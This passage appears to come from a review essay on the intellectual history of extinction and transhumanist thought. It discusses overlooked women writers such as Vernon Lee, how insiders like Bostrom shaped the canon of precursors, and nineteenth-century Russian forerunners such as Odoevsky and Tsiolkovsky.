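Bell and Taillandier discuss only men, which they say reflects a male-dominated movement. But women also wrote about the future in the 1920s. Vernon Lee, the pen name of the essayist Violet Paget, wrote *Proteus, or the Future of Intelligence* (1925) for the To-day and To-morrow series, and Dora Russell and Vera Brittain contributed volumes on women and marriage. Histories of extinction and machines seldom mention these women, partly because of the subjects they wrote about, although Lee's book seems relevant.

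People inside the field have also helped to decide who counts as a precursor. Moynihan was working with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when *X-Risk* came out. Bell and Taillandier chose six writers whom scholars already considered important. As evidence of Esfandiary's importance, they cite histories by Bostrom and More, who are also among the six. Later transhumanists may be right about who influenced them, but sales, reviews and letters from the time are better evidence of who mattered in 1925.

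Newer methods may add to the list of precursors. Blau's *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond*, a British Academy volume that reassesses Skinner's essay, includes chapters on computational methods and on interpretation in the Islamic tradition. Searching digitised newspapers could test Harper's claim that fear of extinction was widespread in the 1920s, and could turn up precursors whom historians have missed.

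Earlier examples exist outside English. According to Moynihan, the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky imagined in 1844 humanity running out of resources and deliberately blowing itself up, eighty years before Churchill asked whether we should all commit suicide. In the 1890s, Nikolai Fedorov and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that people would have to leave the Earth to survive in the long run, more than thirty years before Bernal designed his globes.
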